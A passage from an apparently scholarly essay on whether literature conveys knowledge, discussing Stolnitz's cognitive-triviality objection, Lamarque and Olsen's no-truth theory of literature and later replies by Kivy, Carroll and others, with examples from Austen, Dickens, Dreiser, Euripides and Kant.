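She accepts the last of these but denies that it is an objection. In Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, the student Raskolnikov murders a pawnbroker and half persuades himself that he had the right to. Readers won't learn from the novel that murder is wrong, because they couldn't follow his struggle without already knowing it. Vidmar says they can still come away with a deeper understanding of the principle. That seems right, and needing to know the principle first isn't a problem, since students also need arithmetic before learning algebra. But the cognitivist does have to concede that the principle itself didn't come from the book.

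She uses an everyday example to answer the claim that readers could learn the same things elsewhere. She can find out that there is no milk in the fridge by looking, by asking her sister, by remembering that she finished the last bottle, or by working out how long it has been since she bought any. Her knowledge is no less valuable just because she could have got it another way, so a source doesn't have to be the only one. But all four are good ways to find out about the milk, and the example doesn't address Stolnitz's doubt that fiction is a good way to learn moral truths.

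Kauderer would take the point about other sources further, arguing that a theory of the cognitive value of art should identify a benefit that people can get effectively only from art, because otherwise it is an accident that they got it from art. That is a reasonable demand on a theory of what makes art special, but it is too strong as a test of whether people learn from novels, because history books would fail it too.

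Vidmar responds to the claim that readers already know the truths in a work by saying that they know only the bare outline. Her best example is Dreiser's *An American Tragedy* (1925). Clyde, who is poor and ambitious, gets a factory worker named Roberta pregnant, and they fail to find a doctor who will perform an abortion. Dreiser's first readers knew that abortion was illegal, and Vidmar argues that he used this knowledge to expose a hypocrisy. When a girl from a rich family was in the same trouble, people called it a mistake and rescued her, but they called it a crime when the girl was poor.

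Dreiser's example of doctors' hypocrisy, that they treated rich girls differently, answers the charge of banality. It can be stated in a sentence, it is about the real world, and it isn't a platitude. Many of Dreiser's readers may have preferred not to know it. The example also shows that a cognitivist doesn't always have to give up on stated truths and appeal to "deeper understanding" instead, as Vidmar does with *Crime and Punishment*. But readers who doubted the claim would have needed evidence from outside the novel, such as testimony from doctors.

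The remaining claim is that the truths of literature are so well known as to be trivial. Vidmar says that Stolnitz would have to show that every potential reader already knows everything literature could teach, and that nothing is gained from depicting what is known. This asks too much, because Stolnitz said only that artistic truths are preponderantly banal, and for that he needs to show only that a typical adult already knows a typical lesson. He is probably right about most adults when the lesson is a short moral generalisation, such as that pride leads to injustice or that one shouldn't stand by a wicked friend. He is much less likely to be right about the social facts in old novels, or about lessons as particular as Dreiser's. Vidmar's *Truths and Trivialities of Literature* rests its defence on the weaker claim that readers can benefit from a work even when they already know what it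 tells them, which holds whether or not Stolnitz is right.

### Confirmation, contradiction and expertise

Stolnitz writes, "Art, uniquely, never confirms its truths". His example, which readers can find in Dickens, is that lawsuits over estates moved very slowly through the Court of Chancery in the mid-nineteenth century. In *Bleak House* (1852–53), a case about a will drags on until the legal costs have used up the whole estate. Stolnitz accepts that Chancery was slow, but says that people could have known this before the fiction appeared. People did know, since one litigant petitioned the House of Commons in 1850 about the delay in his case, and a Chancery Reform Association sent its own petition the following year.

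Vidmar replies that passing on a truth is valuable even if someone else discovered it, and that Dickens tells modern readers things about the law that his contemporaries could take for granted. She is right that Stolnitz applies the wrong standard, since pupils learn from a good school textbook even though everything in it was knowable before it appeared.

The example does support his claim about confirmation. A reader with nothing but the story can't tell whether the endless lawsuit is typical or a satirist's exaggeration. Dickens evidently saw this, because he added a preface declaring that what he had written about Chancery was substantially true and describing a real suit that had been going for nearly twenty years. He had to go outside the story to assert this and give evidence for it.

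Stolnitz also thinks that people who took artistic truths seriously would mind when works contradict each other. When two physicists report incompatible results, other physicists try to find out who is wrong. But readers keep both Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, which condemns slavery, and Margaret Mitchell's *Gone with the Wind*, which is nostalgic for the society that practised it. Readers also don't reject a work over a factual error, such as Dickens's reliance on physiognomy, the theory that faces reveal character, or the mistaken account of syphilis on which Ibsen built *Ghosts*.

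Some of these contradictions are only apparent. Kauderer mentions that love saves people in one story and destroys them in another. These lessons contradict each other only if at least one of them is meant to hold always, but Stolnitz has just argued that we can't tell from a story whether its lesson holds always or only sometimes. If he is right, most of the lessons can't contradict each other, so he can't easily make both objections.

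Stowe and Mitchell do contradict each other about how slaveholders treated the people they enslaved. Vidmar explains such conflicts, and the errors, by saying that literature reflects the beliefs of its time. Physiognomy was respectable when Dickens used it, and the mistake about syphilis doesn't spoil Ibsen's portrait of a damaged family. This explains how errors get into good books, but it doesn't help readers spot them. Stolnitz exaggerates if he thinks nobody minds, since critics have attacked Mitchell's picture of slavery for decades. But they rely on the testimony of former slaves and the work of historians, not on the conflict with Stowe's novel. Vidmar concedes that literature doesn't meet the conditions of reliability that people expect of science, and she says that confirmation of what readers take from it comes "from life and experience". She hardly differs from Stolnitz on this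 point.

Stolnitz's remaining charges are that artistic truths "do not require specialists" and are so unrelated to one another that they form no body of knowledge. No later novelist, for example, starts from what Austen established about pride. Kauderer notes that artists do build on earlier work, as James Joyce built *Ulysses* on the *Odyssey*, but only in style and subject matter.

Vidmar calls the lack of specialists the most pressing issue. Like Socrates questioning Ion, she asks what fiction writers know and how they came to know it. She suggests that many learned by observing. Dostoevsky thought his years in a Siberian prison had made him sensitive to the nuances of human psychology. Modern novelists also consult experts, but she isn't sure this is enough.

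She may be conceding too much. Stolnitz counted everyday truths such as "summer is warmer than winter" as knowledge, even though nobody needs a specialist to learn them and they don't form a systematic body of findings. So by his own standard, literature's lack of experts and organised findings shows only that it isn't a science, which few people thought it was. The charge about confirmation is different because everyday knowledge can be confirmed, for instance by waiting for summer and checking that it is warmer.

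His conclusion is milder than his title. He allows that an artistic truth does sometimes, though "only rarely", point to a genuine advance in knowledge, which makes his position hard to refute with a single impressive novel. He doesn't quite deny that literature can give readers knowledge, but he thinks it doesn't do so often or well enough to compare with science, history, religion or ordinary experience.

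### Kant in one line

Vidmar's last reply is that Stolnitz chose the wrong comparison. Philosophers also contradict one another, as Kant contradicted Hume about causes. They make factual mistakes, as Descartes did when he explained the emotions by "animal spirits" moving through the body. They have no method they all accept. If these are reasons to think that literature has no cognitive value, they are equally good reasons to think that philosophy has none, a conclusion few readers of a philosophy journal would want to accept.

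The biologist Jerry Coyne writes in *My article in Quillette* (2025), a post on the site Why Evolution Is True, that neither art nor philosophy can find truth without evidence, although economics and sociology can when they study the world empirically. He is undecided about mathematics, which is a large exception to leave open, because mathematicians plainly find truths without observation. The claim that only empirical study finds truth also doesn't seem to have been established empirically.

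Vidmar doesn't apply the comparison to the charge of banality, where it is most interesting. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argued that people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. A summary as short as Stolnitz's summary of Austen would be "Don't just use people", which nearly everyone who opens the *Groundwork* already believes.

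The book contains a great deal that the slogan doesn't. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home, but does no wrong, because the driver has agreed to it for purposes of his own. A man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep uses the lender *merely* as a means, since the lender couldn't agree if he knew. Kant also applied the principle to how people treat themselves, which is not obvious from the slogan. And he gave an argument for the principle. Each person, he said, necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself, and every other rational being does the same on the same grounds, so the principle holds for everyone.

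The slogan is banal even though the *Groundwork* isn't, so banality can't be a special defect of fiction. Some one-line summaries are informative, however. The inverse square law is one, because nobody could have learned it just by living among falling objects. One-line summaries are banal when they are about things that everyone has long experience of, such as pride, love and being used by other people. Novelists and moral philosophers both write about these, so Stolnitz's charge of banality gives him no reason to rank novelists below moral philosophers, even if it gives him a reason to rank both below physicists.

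The sceptic can answer that the two summaries leave out different things. In the encyclopedia article *Art, Truth in*, the cognitivist points out that philosophical claims don't rest on empirical evidence, so a philosophical novel can hardly be faulted for lacking it. The sceptic replies that philosophers do offer arguments and analysis, which artworks characteristically lack. Jean-Paul Sartre's novel *Nausea* may state and illustrate the claim that human beings are free, but it contains no argument for that claim, so a reader who adopts the belief holds it without support.

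Kant's argument makes a difference, because a person who doubts his slogan can go back to the *Groundwork* and find the step she rejects. Many have rejected the move from "everyone regards his own existence as an end" to "I must regard everyone's existence as an end", which doesn't obviously follow. If she doubts Stolnitz's sentence about pride and goes back to Austen, she will find Elizabeth and Darcy again in more detail, but no argument. Fiction that argues for its moral claims is the exception. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, for example, Ivan argues at length that no future harmony could justify the suffering of children, and philosophers discuss his argument as they would any other.

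Still, people's confidence in Kant's principle depends less on his argument than the sceptic implies. Most people who accept the principle have never read the argument, and many philosophers who have read it and find it unconvincing still accept the principle. They do so largely because it gives the right answer in cases like the lying borrower's, and the borrower is fictional, just as Mr Wickham is. If a judgment about the borrower can support a moral principle, it is hard to see why a judgment about Wickham's slander of Darcy couldn't support one too.

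As with Putnam's example from Céline, this helps only with lessons about right and wrong, such as the lesson that it is unjust to condemn a man on the word of a flatterer. "Pride keeps attractive people apart" is a claim about how people behave, and Stolnitz treated it as a typical lesson.

The sceptic in *Art, Truth in* also observes that even critics who write as if works of art made philosophical claims don't argue about whether those claims are true. A critic of *Nausea* can write a whole book on how Sartre presents freedom without asking whether human beings are free. Vidmar's critics, who attack novels for shallow psychology, are a partial exception, but they usually demand that the characters be believable.

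## 1994: Lamarque and Olsen's no-truth theory of literature

Stolnitz complained that the truths people find in art are mostly banal. Two years later, Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen argued in *Truth, Fiction, and Literature* that even profound truths would not make a work better as literature. The book still dominates the discussion. In their *Introduction* to a journal issue for its thirtieth anniversary, Vidmar Jovanović, Slugan and Grčki (2024) write that it is hard to find a scholar of literature who doesn't engage with its ideas. This exaggerates the book's influence, though only slightly among philosophers.

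Lamarque and Olsen were not sceptics about truth. According to Della Zazzera's *Truth and Art* (2013), they spend much of the book attacking literary theorists who held that historians and scientists construct their truths much as novelists construct plots. Their own account of truth is deliberately thin: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. They reply to the theorists that a historian's account may well be a construction, but the historian, unlike a novelist, still presents it as how things were.

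The book defends two theses that are easily confused. The thesis about fiction is that someone who writes a story invites readers to imagine things and does not thereby assert them. The thesis about literature is that judging a work as literature does not include judging whether anything it implies is true. A person could accept either thesis and reject the other. Someone might agree that novelists assert nothing but still think a novel is better if its lesson is true. Someone else might think that novelists constantly assert things, but that the truth of those assertions doesn't make their novels better.

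### An invitation to imagine

Lamarque and Olsen define fiction by what authors and readers do with a text. As Mikkonen (2009) sets out in *The Realistic Fallacy*, they hold that a text is fiction if its author presents it intending readers to take the fictive stance towards it, and to do so because they recognise this intention. Lamarque and Olsen call this definition broadly Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who explained a speaker's meaning in terms of the effect the speaker intends to have on an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention.

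A reader who takes the fictive stance reflects on what the sentences mean and fills in whatever the author has left out. She makes believe that the sentences are true and describe real people and places, even when she knows otherwise. She does not infer from a sentence that the author believes it. All this depends on conventions of storytelling. Novitz reports in *The Trouble with Truth*, a review of the book, that people master these conventions at an early age.

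Truth plays no part in the definition. A novel would still be a novel if every sentence in it turned out to be true by coincidence. *The Problem of the Fictive Stance* (Wolstenholme 2008) quotes one of the book's examples, in which someone recounts the Entebbe raid, the Israeli rescue of hostages in Uganda in 1976, thinking it is a made-up story. That person is telling fiction even though the events are real.

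Lamarque and Olsen use the example of a libel case over Jilly Cooper's novel *Rivals* (1988), whose villain, Lord Anthony Bullingham, was a corrupt and adulterous television magnate. William Bullingham, the director of Cotswold Cable Television, sued. Like the character, he had a large house in the Cotswolds, a taste for BMWs and Rottweilers, and a wife who was an expert gardener, although he doesn't seem to have shared the character's vices. He received a settlement, and the publisher agreed to rename the villain. Lamarque and Olsen assume for the sake of argument that Cooper knew nothing about him. In that case, they say, the novel was not about him, however well the description fitted, because resemblance is not enough for reference.

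They are probably right about the novel's subject. But a reader who knew the local television business might have believed the worst of William Bullingham anyway, and English courts have long held that a writer can libel a stranger by accident. The definition covers what an author invites readers to do, but readers may not do it.

### The first sentence of *Anna Karenina*

Tolstoy begins *Anna Karenina* by saying that happy families are all alike, while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Searle took this sentence, which names no invented person, to be a real assertion. If he was right, a reader can reasonably ask whether Tolstoy had observed enough happy families to support it.

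Lamarque and Olsen reject Searle's idea that a work can alternate between fiction and non-fiction, because readers would have to keep changing their attitude. On their account, Tolstoy offers the first sentence in the same spirit as the ones that follow, which describe a household in confusion after a wife discovers her husband's affair with a former governess. Readers consider the idea about families, make believe that it is true, and let it guide what they imagine. They expect this family's unhappiness to be of a particular kind, and they look for a happy family to compare with it. Tolstoy may well have believed the sentence, but the conventions of storytelling don't commit him to it.

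The novelist John Barth's remarks support this view well. He writes in *In the Beginning, Once Upon a Time* that he happens to disagree with Tolstoy's sentence but will carry it to his grave as a wonderful way to start a story. He thinks the sentence is false but still works as an opening. However, Barth did ask himself whether it was true, so being invited to imagine something evidently doesn't stop a reader from also judging whether it is true.

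The novel also gives readers some reason to doubt its first sentence. Levin and Kitty, its happiest couple, quarrel in the early months of their marriage, and near the end Levin, though by then a contented husband and father, hides a rope for fear that he will hang himself. A reader who was only making believe that happy families are all alike would find this confusing. It seems more natural to treat the sentence as a claim to test against the marriages that follow, which is closer to how people treat an assertion than Lamarque and Olsen allow.

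### Satire and other exceptions

Wolstenholme argues that readers often have to think about what is true just to follow a story. In J. B. Priestley's play *An Inspector Calls*, set in 1912, the businessman Arthur Birling boasts that the *Titanic* is unsinkable and that Europe's quarrels will end peacefully. Audiences know he is wrong on both counts, so they conclude that he is ignorant and begin to question his defence of capitalism.

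Lamarque and Olsen can accommodate this example. Priestley invites the audience to imagine that Birling makes these boasts, not that they are true. The audience already knows that the *Titanic* sank and uses that knowledge to understand Birling's character.

Satire is harder for Lamarque and Olsen to explain. George Orwell's *Animal Farm* never mentions Stalin, but a reader who takes it as only a story about pigs has misunderstood it. Wolstenholme points out that readers could not work out that the pig Napoleon stands for Stalin without comparing the farm with the Russian Revolution as they read. Readers also conclude that Orwell thought Stalin had betrayed the revolution. The fictive stance is supposed to block this kind of inference about an author's beliefs, but here the inference is correct.

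Lamarque and Olsen concede that the reader of an effective satire recognises "its essential truth to the actual phenomenon it satirizes". The philosopher Gregory Currie replied in a review that truth must then be part of what makes the satire effective. This seems unanswerable, and it also damages their thesis about literature, because a satire that gets its target badly wrong is worse as satire, not just less informative. They could treat satire as a special case, but Wolstenholme lists Swift, Dryden, Pope, Twain, Shaw and Waugh among the writers they would have to exempt.

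Wolstenholme also questions the claim that readers can't comfortably change their attitude as they read. In conversation, people move between jokes, lies and plain statements without noticing any strain. Jostein Gaarder's *Sophie's World* combines a mystery with a history of philosophy, and Wolstenholme remembers both clearly but doesn't recall finding it tiresome to switch between them. If people read this way, Lamarque and Olsen lose their main reason for denying that Tolstoy could have begun a work of fiction with an assertion.

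In *Truth and Literature*, Farley (2010) argues that literary works often do assert truths. Farley relies on J. L. Austin's distinction between a locutionary act, which is uttering words with a certain meaning, and an illocutionary act, which is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as warning, promising or asserting. "The ice is thin" has the same meaning in a grammar lesson as at the edge of a pond, but it is a warning only at the pond. Farley thinks defenders of the no-truth theory treat a novel like the sentence in the grammar lesson. If an author uses a novel to assert something, critics may ask how well the author did it, which includes asking whether the assertion is true. People value Sartre's *Nausea* and Camus's *The Stranger*, for example, as much for their philosophical insight as for their style.

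This isn't quite fair to Lamarque and Olsen, because inviting people to imagine something is an illocutionary act too. But Farley only needs the point that an author can invite readers to imagine something and make an assertion at the same time, which Lamarque and Olsen don't deny. Della Zazzera quotes a passage in which they see no special difficulty in explaining how a speaker conveys a belief through fiction, or through hints and insinuations.

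Lamarque and Olsen's first thesis is weaker than the claim that fiction asserts nothing. They show that an author does not vouch for anything just by writing a story. An anti-cognitivist who claims that a particular author has vouched for nothing must look at the particular book, and the claim would be false of *Animal Farm*, because readers can hold Orwell to what he implied about Stalin. How far they should trust him depends on what he knew about Russia, which they can't learn from the story.

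### Wieland on compelled belief

Wieland (2024), in *Escaping Fiction*, challenges Lamarque and Olsen without relying on anything a novel's author asserts. Wieland accepts that forming beliefs by imagining things is normally a mistake, since nobody should believe that a man loves her just because she imagines that he does. But Wieland argues that literary fiction has a norm of compelling readers to form beliefs about the world as it is, and that a skilful novelist can make it reasonable for them to do so.

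The main example is Douglas Stuart's *Shuggie Bain*, a novel about a boy growing up in poverty with his alcoholic mother, Agnes, in 1980s Glasgow. Wieland observes that the novel is about Shuggie and Agnes, who are invented, but also about mothers and sons, addiction and the economic policies of the time, and more abstractly about love, loss and belonging. Stuart could have given Glasgow warm, sunny winters if his story had needed them. On Wieland's view, he could not portray the wish to belong however he liked, because that wish is real and a story about it can be true or false to it.

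Wieland explains the change in belief by the reader's susceptibilities, which are beliefs the reader holds only weakly, or would like to hold but lacks the confidence for. A reader might half believe, for example, that even someone in the last stages of alcoholism wants to go on living. A good novelist finds these susceptibilities and works on them until the reader is convinced. Because they differ from reader to reader, the same novel may change one reader's mind but not another's.

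This is a plausible account of how novels persuade people. But persuasion may be only a common effect of literature and not a norm of it, since a reader who already understood addiction could finish *Shuggie Bain* with the same beliefs as before and think it a masterpiece. Propagandists can also exploit the same susceptibility. Wieland accepts that some viewers of *Jaws* come to think their local waters more dangerous than they are, and says that they ought not to. The reader of *Shuggie Bain* is better off than those viewers only if Stuart portrays alcoholism accurately. A reader with no experience of alcoholism has to trust that he does, and the strength of her conviction isn't evidence of it, because the viewers of *Jaws* are convinced too.

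### A theme in *Hippolytus*

Lamarque and Olsen's thesis about literature has a longer history than their account of the fictive stance. Farley traces it through several earlier philosophers, including Arnold Isenberg, who wrote in 1955 that belief and aesthetic experience are "mutually exclusive". In *Literature and the Nugget of Knowledge*, an interview published by Cools and Verheyen (2019), Lamarque recalls that the name "no-truth" came from an opponent, R. K. Elliott, and that he and Olsen adopted it "rather cheekily".

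For Lamarque and Olsen, "literature" is a term of praise, unlike "fiction". A made-up story may be good for sending a child to sleep or teaching a moral, but it has no particular value just because someone made it up. Readers who approach a text as literature take what the book calls the literary stance. They expect it to present something of human interest in a complex and coherent form. The human interest comes from a theme. In the greatest works the theme is perennial, meaning that a culture keeps returning to it, as with free will. A topical theme matters to a certain group for a certain time. Noël Carroll objected in his review of the book that a critic can find a perennial theme behind almost any topical one, such as hypocrisy behind Dreiser's treatment of the abortion laws.

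One of the book's examples is Euripides's *Hippolytus*, which Olsen had already discussed in *Thematic Concepts* (1983). Hippolytus, the son of King Theseus of Athens, devotes himself to the chaste goddess Artemis and rejects Aphrodite, the goddess of love. Aphrodite takes revenge by making his stepmother, Phaedra, fall in love with him. When Phaedra's nurse tells him of her love, he furiously denounces both women. Phaedra kills herself to save her honour and leaves a note accusing him of rape. Theseus believes the note, banishes his son, and prays to the sea god Poseidon to kill him. A monster from the sea frightens Hippolytus's horses, and he is fatally injured. Artemis then tells Theseus the truth, and father and son reconcile before Hippolytus dies.

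Olsen calls this the play's subject, and anyone who understands the language can report it. Identifying a theme takes more work. According to the 1994 book, the concepts of freedom, determinism, responsibility and weakness of will let a reader see the play as presenting a general conflict. Each concept can be matched to part of the play. Determinism fits Aphrodite's role, because Phaedra did not choose her passion. Weakness of will fits Phaedra's speech about how people often know what is right and fail to do it. Responsibility applies to both Phaedra and Theseus. She can't help her love but could have chosen not to write the note, and he is the victim of a lie but curses his son without waiting for proof. Freedom fits the last scene, in which Hippolytus chooses to forgive his father even though a goddess has arranged his death.

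A reader might sum all this up by saying that people are responsible for what they do, even when they did not choose the desires that led them to it. Philosophers have disputed this thesis for centuries. Lamarque and Olsen don't object to the summary. They think it helps the reader see how the scenes belong together, whether or not it is true. Two people who disagree about free will can agree that Euripides has treated it powerfully, much as they can agree about the scenes with Aphrodite although neither believes in her.

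Lamarque and Olsen oppose what they call the Propositional Theory of Literary Truth, the view that a literary work implies a thesis and that part of appreciating the work is judging whether the thesis is true. They complain that nobody has explained clearly enough what "implies" means here. They accept only that readers use general statements to organise the events of a story. They say a theme can be interesting or uninteresting, but can't be true or false.

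Lamarque thinks a theme can be put in a sentence without becoming a thesis, which Beardsley would have denied. In the interview he says that a critic who writes "Individuals can never escape their past" may be identifying a theme, if the critic is using the sentence to shed light on the book rather than on the world. He gives the example of Kafka's *The Trial*, in which an authority that Josef K. doesn't understand arrests and eventually kills him. In the world of the novel, people are helpless before mindless power. Lamarque would like to think that this isn't true of human life in general, but he doesn't admire the novel any less for that.

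He makes a similar point about *King Lear*. Some critics read the play as showing that the world is meaningless, and others as showing that suffering leads to redemption. If the text supports both readings, a reader can find both powerful, although they can't both be true.

These examples show that a work can be great even if its view of life is false. Farley, who rejects the no-truth theory, adds in its favour that readers dislike preachy stories even when they agree with the message. But none of this shows that truth is irrelevant to literary value. Good service is a merit in a restaurant, even though people return to restaurants with terrible service if the food is good enough. To exclude truth altogether, Lamarque and Olsen need the further claim that judging a work's truth is not part of the practice of reading literature.

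### Whether critics judge truth

Lamarque and Olsen's critics have therefore looked at what readers and writers do. M. W. Rowe, whose 1997 article Della Zazzera discusses, cites the end of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", which equates beauty with truth. Critics have argued at length about whether these lines are true, and Rowe concludes that questions of meaning often can't be separated from questions of truth. Della Zazzera replies that a critic only has to decide what part the lines play in the poem, and that whether they are true doesn't constrain how to read them.

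That seems too strong. T. S. Eliot called Keats's line about beauty and truth a serious blemish on a beautiful poem, and said that either he had failed to understand it or it was untrue. He was judging the poem as a poem. A critic who is sure the line is false also has a reason to look for another reading, such as one in which Keats is reporting the urn's limited view of life and not his own.

Rowe's other well-known case is a mistake in William Golding's *Lord of the Flies*. The hunters steal Piggy's glasses to light fires, and without them he can't see the rock that kills him. But Piggy is short-sighted, and lenses for short sight spread light out instead of concentrating it, so they couldn't have lit anything. Rowe thinks the mistake harms the novel, because readers who know about it must work to suppress that knowledge. Della Zazzera answers that readers of fiction suppress such knowledge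 all the time, and that Golding could have fixed the mistake by making Piggy long-sighted. What matters is that the boys took the glasses for their own use and didn't care whether Piggy could see.

Della Zazzera's reply about the glasses works only because lenses have so little to do with the novel's theme. The mistake would be much worse if Golding had been wrong about boys. Virvidakis (2013), in *La critique littéraire a-t-elle besoin du concept de vérité ?*, imagines a novel presented as realistic whose characters behave so naively that they bear no relation to human psychology as people know it. Unless the novel was a parody, its ending would make no sense and it would fail as art. So a good novel may need to be accurate about people even if it needn't contain a true thesis.

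Pitari (2022), in *In Defense of Literary Truth*, points to writers who judge their own work by its truth. W. H. Auden came to think that his famous line "We must love one another or die" was a lie, because we must die anyway. He changed "or" to "and", then cut the whole stanza, and finally decided that the entire poem suffered from "an incurable dishonesty" and should be scrapped. He read the line rather literally, and many readers still love the poem, but it is hard to deny that he was making a literary judgment.

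Pitari also quotes critics of *Hamlet*. Coleridge thought Shakespeare wanted to impress on his audience that action is the chief end of existence. Lily Campbell thought Shakespeare was showing that people are slaves to their passions, and Morris Weitz that life is a mystery with no convincing solution. Pitari stresses that these critics, though they disagree, all think the play embodies some truth. Lamarque and Olsen could answer that each critic uses the supposed truth to explain the play. In the remarks Pitari quotes, none of the three argues that it is true.

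Della Zazzera reports a survey that offered people eight possible reasons for reading novels. Of those who answered, 57.9 per cent agreed that they read to learn something about people. They could be mistaken about what they learn, but the survey is evidence of what ordinary readers are looking for.

Lamarque and Olsen can say that readers who care about truth have a legitimate interest in novels, but not a literary one. Rowe says that wanting to know what life was like in a certain era is a good literary reason to read a historical novel. Lamarque and Olsen would reply that it is a historian's reason. But they define literature by a social practice, and if poets, critics and most ordinary readers care about truth when they read, that concern looks like part of the practice. Virvidakis, drawing on Alison Denham and Novitz, concludes that Lamarque and Olsen are telling critics how they ought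 to proceed without having shown that this would improve criticism. Novitz also doubts that they can separate the conventions that make a reading literary from those that merely guide it, as the rules of chess differ from advice about openings. A critic discussing a novel of ideas may have to consider whether the ideas are true.

Peter Kivy went further and denied that there is a separate literary value. If he was right, people can ask what is good about *Hippolytus*, but it makes no sense to ask which of its merits are strictly literary.

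### The charge of incoherence

Virvidakis suspects that the no-truth theory may even be incoherent. Lamarque and Olsen exclude truth from literary judgment, but they also believe that some themes are of universal human interest and some values are universal, and they evidently think these beliefs are true. Virvidakis adds that a novelist's treatment of guilt or jealousy seems to interest people because it describes these feelings correctly. Currie had similarly complained that trying to explain what makes something interesting without mentioning truth is unpromising.

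Calling the theory "incoherent" is too harsh. It may be true that people everywhere care about free will, but this is a truth about people, and a critic can rely on it without judging whether anything in *Hippolytus* is true. A question can also interest people when nobody knows the answer. The complaint does succeed when it concerns how an author develops the theme. If Othello's jealousy resembled nothing that real people feel, jealousy would hardly be the play's theme. To recognise the theme, a reader has to judge that real jealousy is at least roughly like this.

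Lamarque and Olsen came close to granting this. In a passage that Della Zazzera quotes at length, they admit that it doesn't sound strange to speak of "imaginative truth", and that they needn't object if people only mean that an author has brought a theme to life. They preferred to avoid the word "truth" because it tempts people to judge literature by the standards of science, history and philosophy. Stolnitz gives some grounds for this reasonable worry, since he measured novels against the inverse square law. But the worry is about word choice, and it doesn't support the claim that accuracy about human beings is irrelevant to a novel's merit.

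### What Lamarque later said

Arthur Cools and Leen Verheyen interviewed Lamarque in York in July 2018, together with the literary scholar Derek Attridge. Lamarque told them that the no-truth theory is essentially a view about value. He said it would be absurd to deny that novels usually have real settings and that readers can learn facts from them about places, periods, dress and manners. He also agreed that Shakespeare's tragedies and the great Russian novels explore deep questions about human behaviour. But he rejects the idea that people value such works for truths they can extract. He thinks people value the experience of following an author's imagination through a subject, in that author's words, which a summary of the lesson doesn't give them.

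This clarification makes the theory more plausible but less useful to an anti-cognitivist. The theory contradicts literary cognitivism only about what makes literature valuable, not about whether readers can learn from it. Similarly, a museum may display an old map solely for the beauty of its engraving, but the map could still be accurate enough for a sailor to trust.

The same holds for moral beliefs. Suppose someone comes away from *Hippolytus* convinced that it is wrong to condemn a person on a single accusation without hearing his side. If the no-truth theory is correct, her conviction adds nothing to the play's merit as literature. But the theory does not imply that her conviction is false, or that she has no good reason for it.

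To show that, an anti-cognitivist needs other arguments, such as Putnam's point that a novelist's vision is only a hypothesis. Virvidakis notes that Lamarque and Olsen also use such arguments, including the familiar charges that the lessons of novels are banal and unsupported. These objections are substantial, but they don't depend on the theory of the literary stance, so they have to be judged separately.

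Lamarque and Olsen even describe one way in which fiction can improve a reader's thinking. They write that imagining unfamiliar situations can enrich people's stock of concepts, and that readers may then use these concepts elsewhere. The woman who has seen *Hippolytus* may recognise Theseus's mistake when a friend is about to make it. She could then check the idea against her friend's actual situation as well as the play.

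## 1997 to 2011: replies in which the reader supplies the evidence

Lamarque and Olsen allowed that readers can take ideas from a play into their own lives and check them there, but they thought someone who does this is no longer reading the play as literature. Peter Kivy disagreed. In a 1997 chapter, "The Laboratory of Fictional Truth", he argued that a novel can present a hypothesis, and that readers appreciate the novel partly by testing the hypothesis themselves.

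### Tests between sittings

Few people read a long novel in one sitting. As Harold explains, Kivy counts the days between sittings and the weeks after the last page as part of the experience of reading it. In that time readers can compare what the novel suggests with what they remember and what other people tell them. The first readers of *Bleak House* had plenty of time, because Dickens published it in monthly parts from March 1852 to September 1853. Anyone who doubted his account of the Court of Chancery could ask a solicitor before the next part appeared.

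Kivy also answered the observation that critics rarely argue about whether a novel's thesis is true. In a passage that Gibson quotes, Kivy writes that the critic's job is to make the hypothesis available, and that readers then confirm or disconfirm it for themselves. If readers do the testing in their heads, published criticism is unlikely to show it, and it is hard to find out how many readers do it at all.

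On this account it doesn't matter much whether novelists assert anything, since a hypothesis can be worth testing even if nobody vouches for it. The charge of banality is weaker too, because a reader may have the evidence for a conclusion without having drawn it. A woman may have known several proud and unjust people for years, for example, but not connected the two faults until she read Austen's novel. Kivy concedes that the evidence isn't in the book, though, so support for the hypothesis depends on how good the reader's own evidence is.

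A reader's experience is better at refuting some lessons than at confirming others. She can refute Putnam's example from Céline, that all human beings are hateful, by remembering one kind person. One instance is also enough to confirm a lesson about what may happen. But most interesting lessons are about what usually happens, and for these her friends and relatives are a small, unrepresentative sample. A white reader in Atlanta who read *Gone with the Wind* in 1936 could compare Mitchell's picture of slavery with family stories, which in many families matched it. She could do everything Kivy asks and become more confident of something false.

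Bias is harder to correct than narrow experience, because the hypothesis affects which memories come to mind. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth checks Wickham's story about Darcy against her memory of Darcy admitting to an unforgiving temper, and she decides that the story fits. Her test goes wrong because she already dislikes Darcy, and because the neighbours she might ask know no more about him than she does. She discovers her mistake only when Darcy's letter gives her facts she couldn't have known and names a witness who can confirm them.

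Readers sometimes have to go and find evidence. Shum imagines a man, William, who thinks the state should leave homeless people to rely on private charity. William decides to test this view by imagining himself sleeping rough in the north of England. First he has to look up how cold the nights get there and how likely a homeless person is to receive help. Shum points out that this research isn't part of the imagining. A good novel about homelessness might save William some of the trouble, but only if he had reason to think the novelist had done the research.

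### Carroll's three arguments

Noël Carroll looked for a kind of knowledge that would not need such research. His 2002 article "The Wheel of Virtue" begins by setting out the opposing case as three arguments. Baccarini (2010) restates them with examples in *Reflective Equilibrium, Art and Moral Knowledge*.

According to the familiar banality argument, art gives people only beliefs they already have. Viewers of *Downfall*, the 2004 film about Hitler's last days, for example, need to know a good deal about Nazism just to follow it. The no-evidence argument is that knowledge requires the kind of support that scientists and courts demand, which art doesn't provide. J. M. Coetzee's *Disgrace* describes South Africa after apartheid but gives readers no evidence that its description is accurate. According to the no-argument argument, artworks contain no arguments for the beliefs in question and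 critics don't offer any when discussing them, which suggests that finding truth isn't one of art's aims.

These don't quite match the three claims that make up the cognitive triviality objection. Carroll divides the complaint about warrant in two and leaves out the claim that fiction asserts nothing. He can leave it out because he goes on to compare fiction with philosophers' thought experiments, and nobody asserts that the events in a thought experiment took place.

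One of the oldest is in the first book of Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus suggests that justice is telling the truth and paying back what one owes. Socrates asks about a man who borrows weapons from a friend, who then goes mad and demands them back. Everyone present agrees that it would be wrong to return them, so the definition fails.

Socrates can refute Cephalus's definition with an imaginary madman because the definition was supposed to cover every possible case, including those that have never happened. People who have the concept of justice can tell without a survey whether returning the weapons would be just, much as native speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical. The evidence is their own ability to apply the concept, and Socrates' story gives them an occasion to use it.

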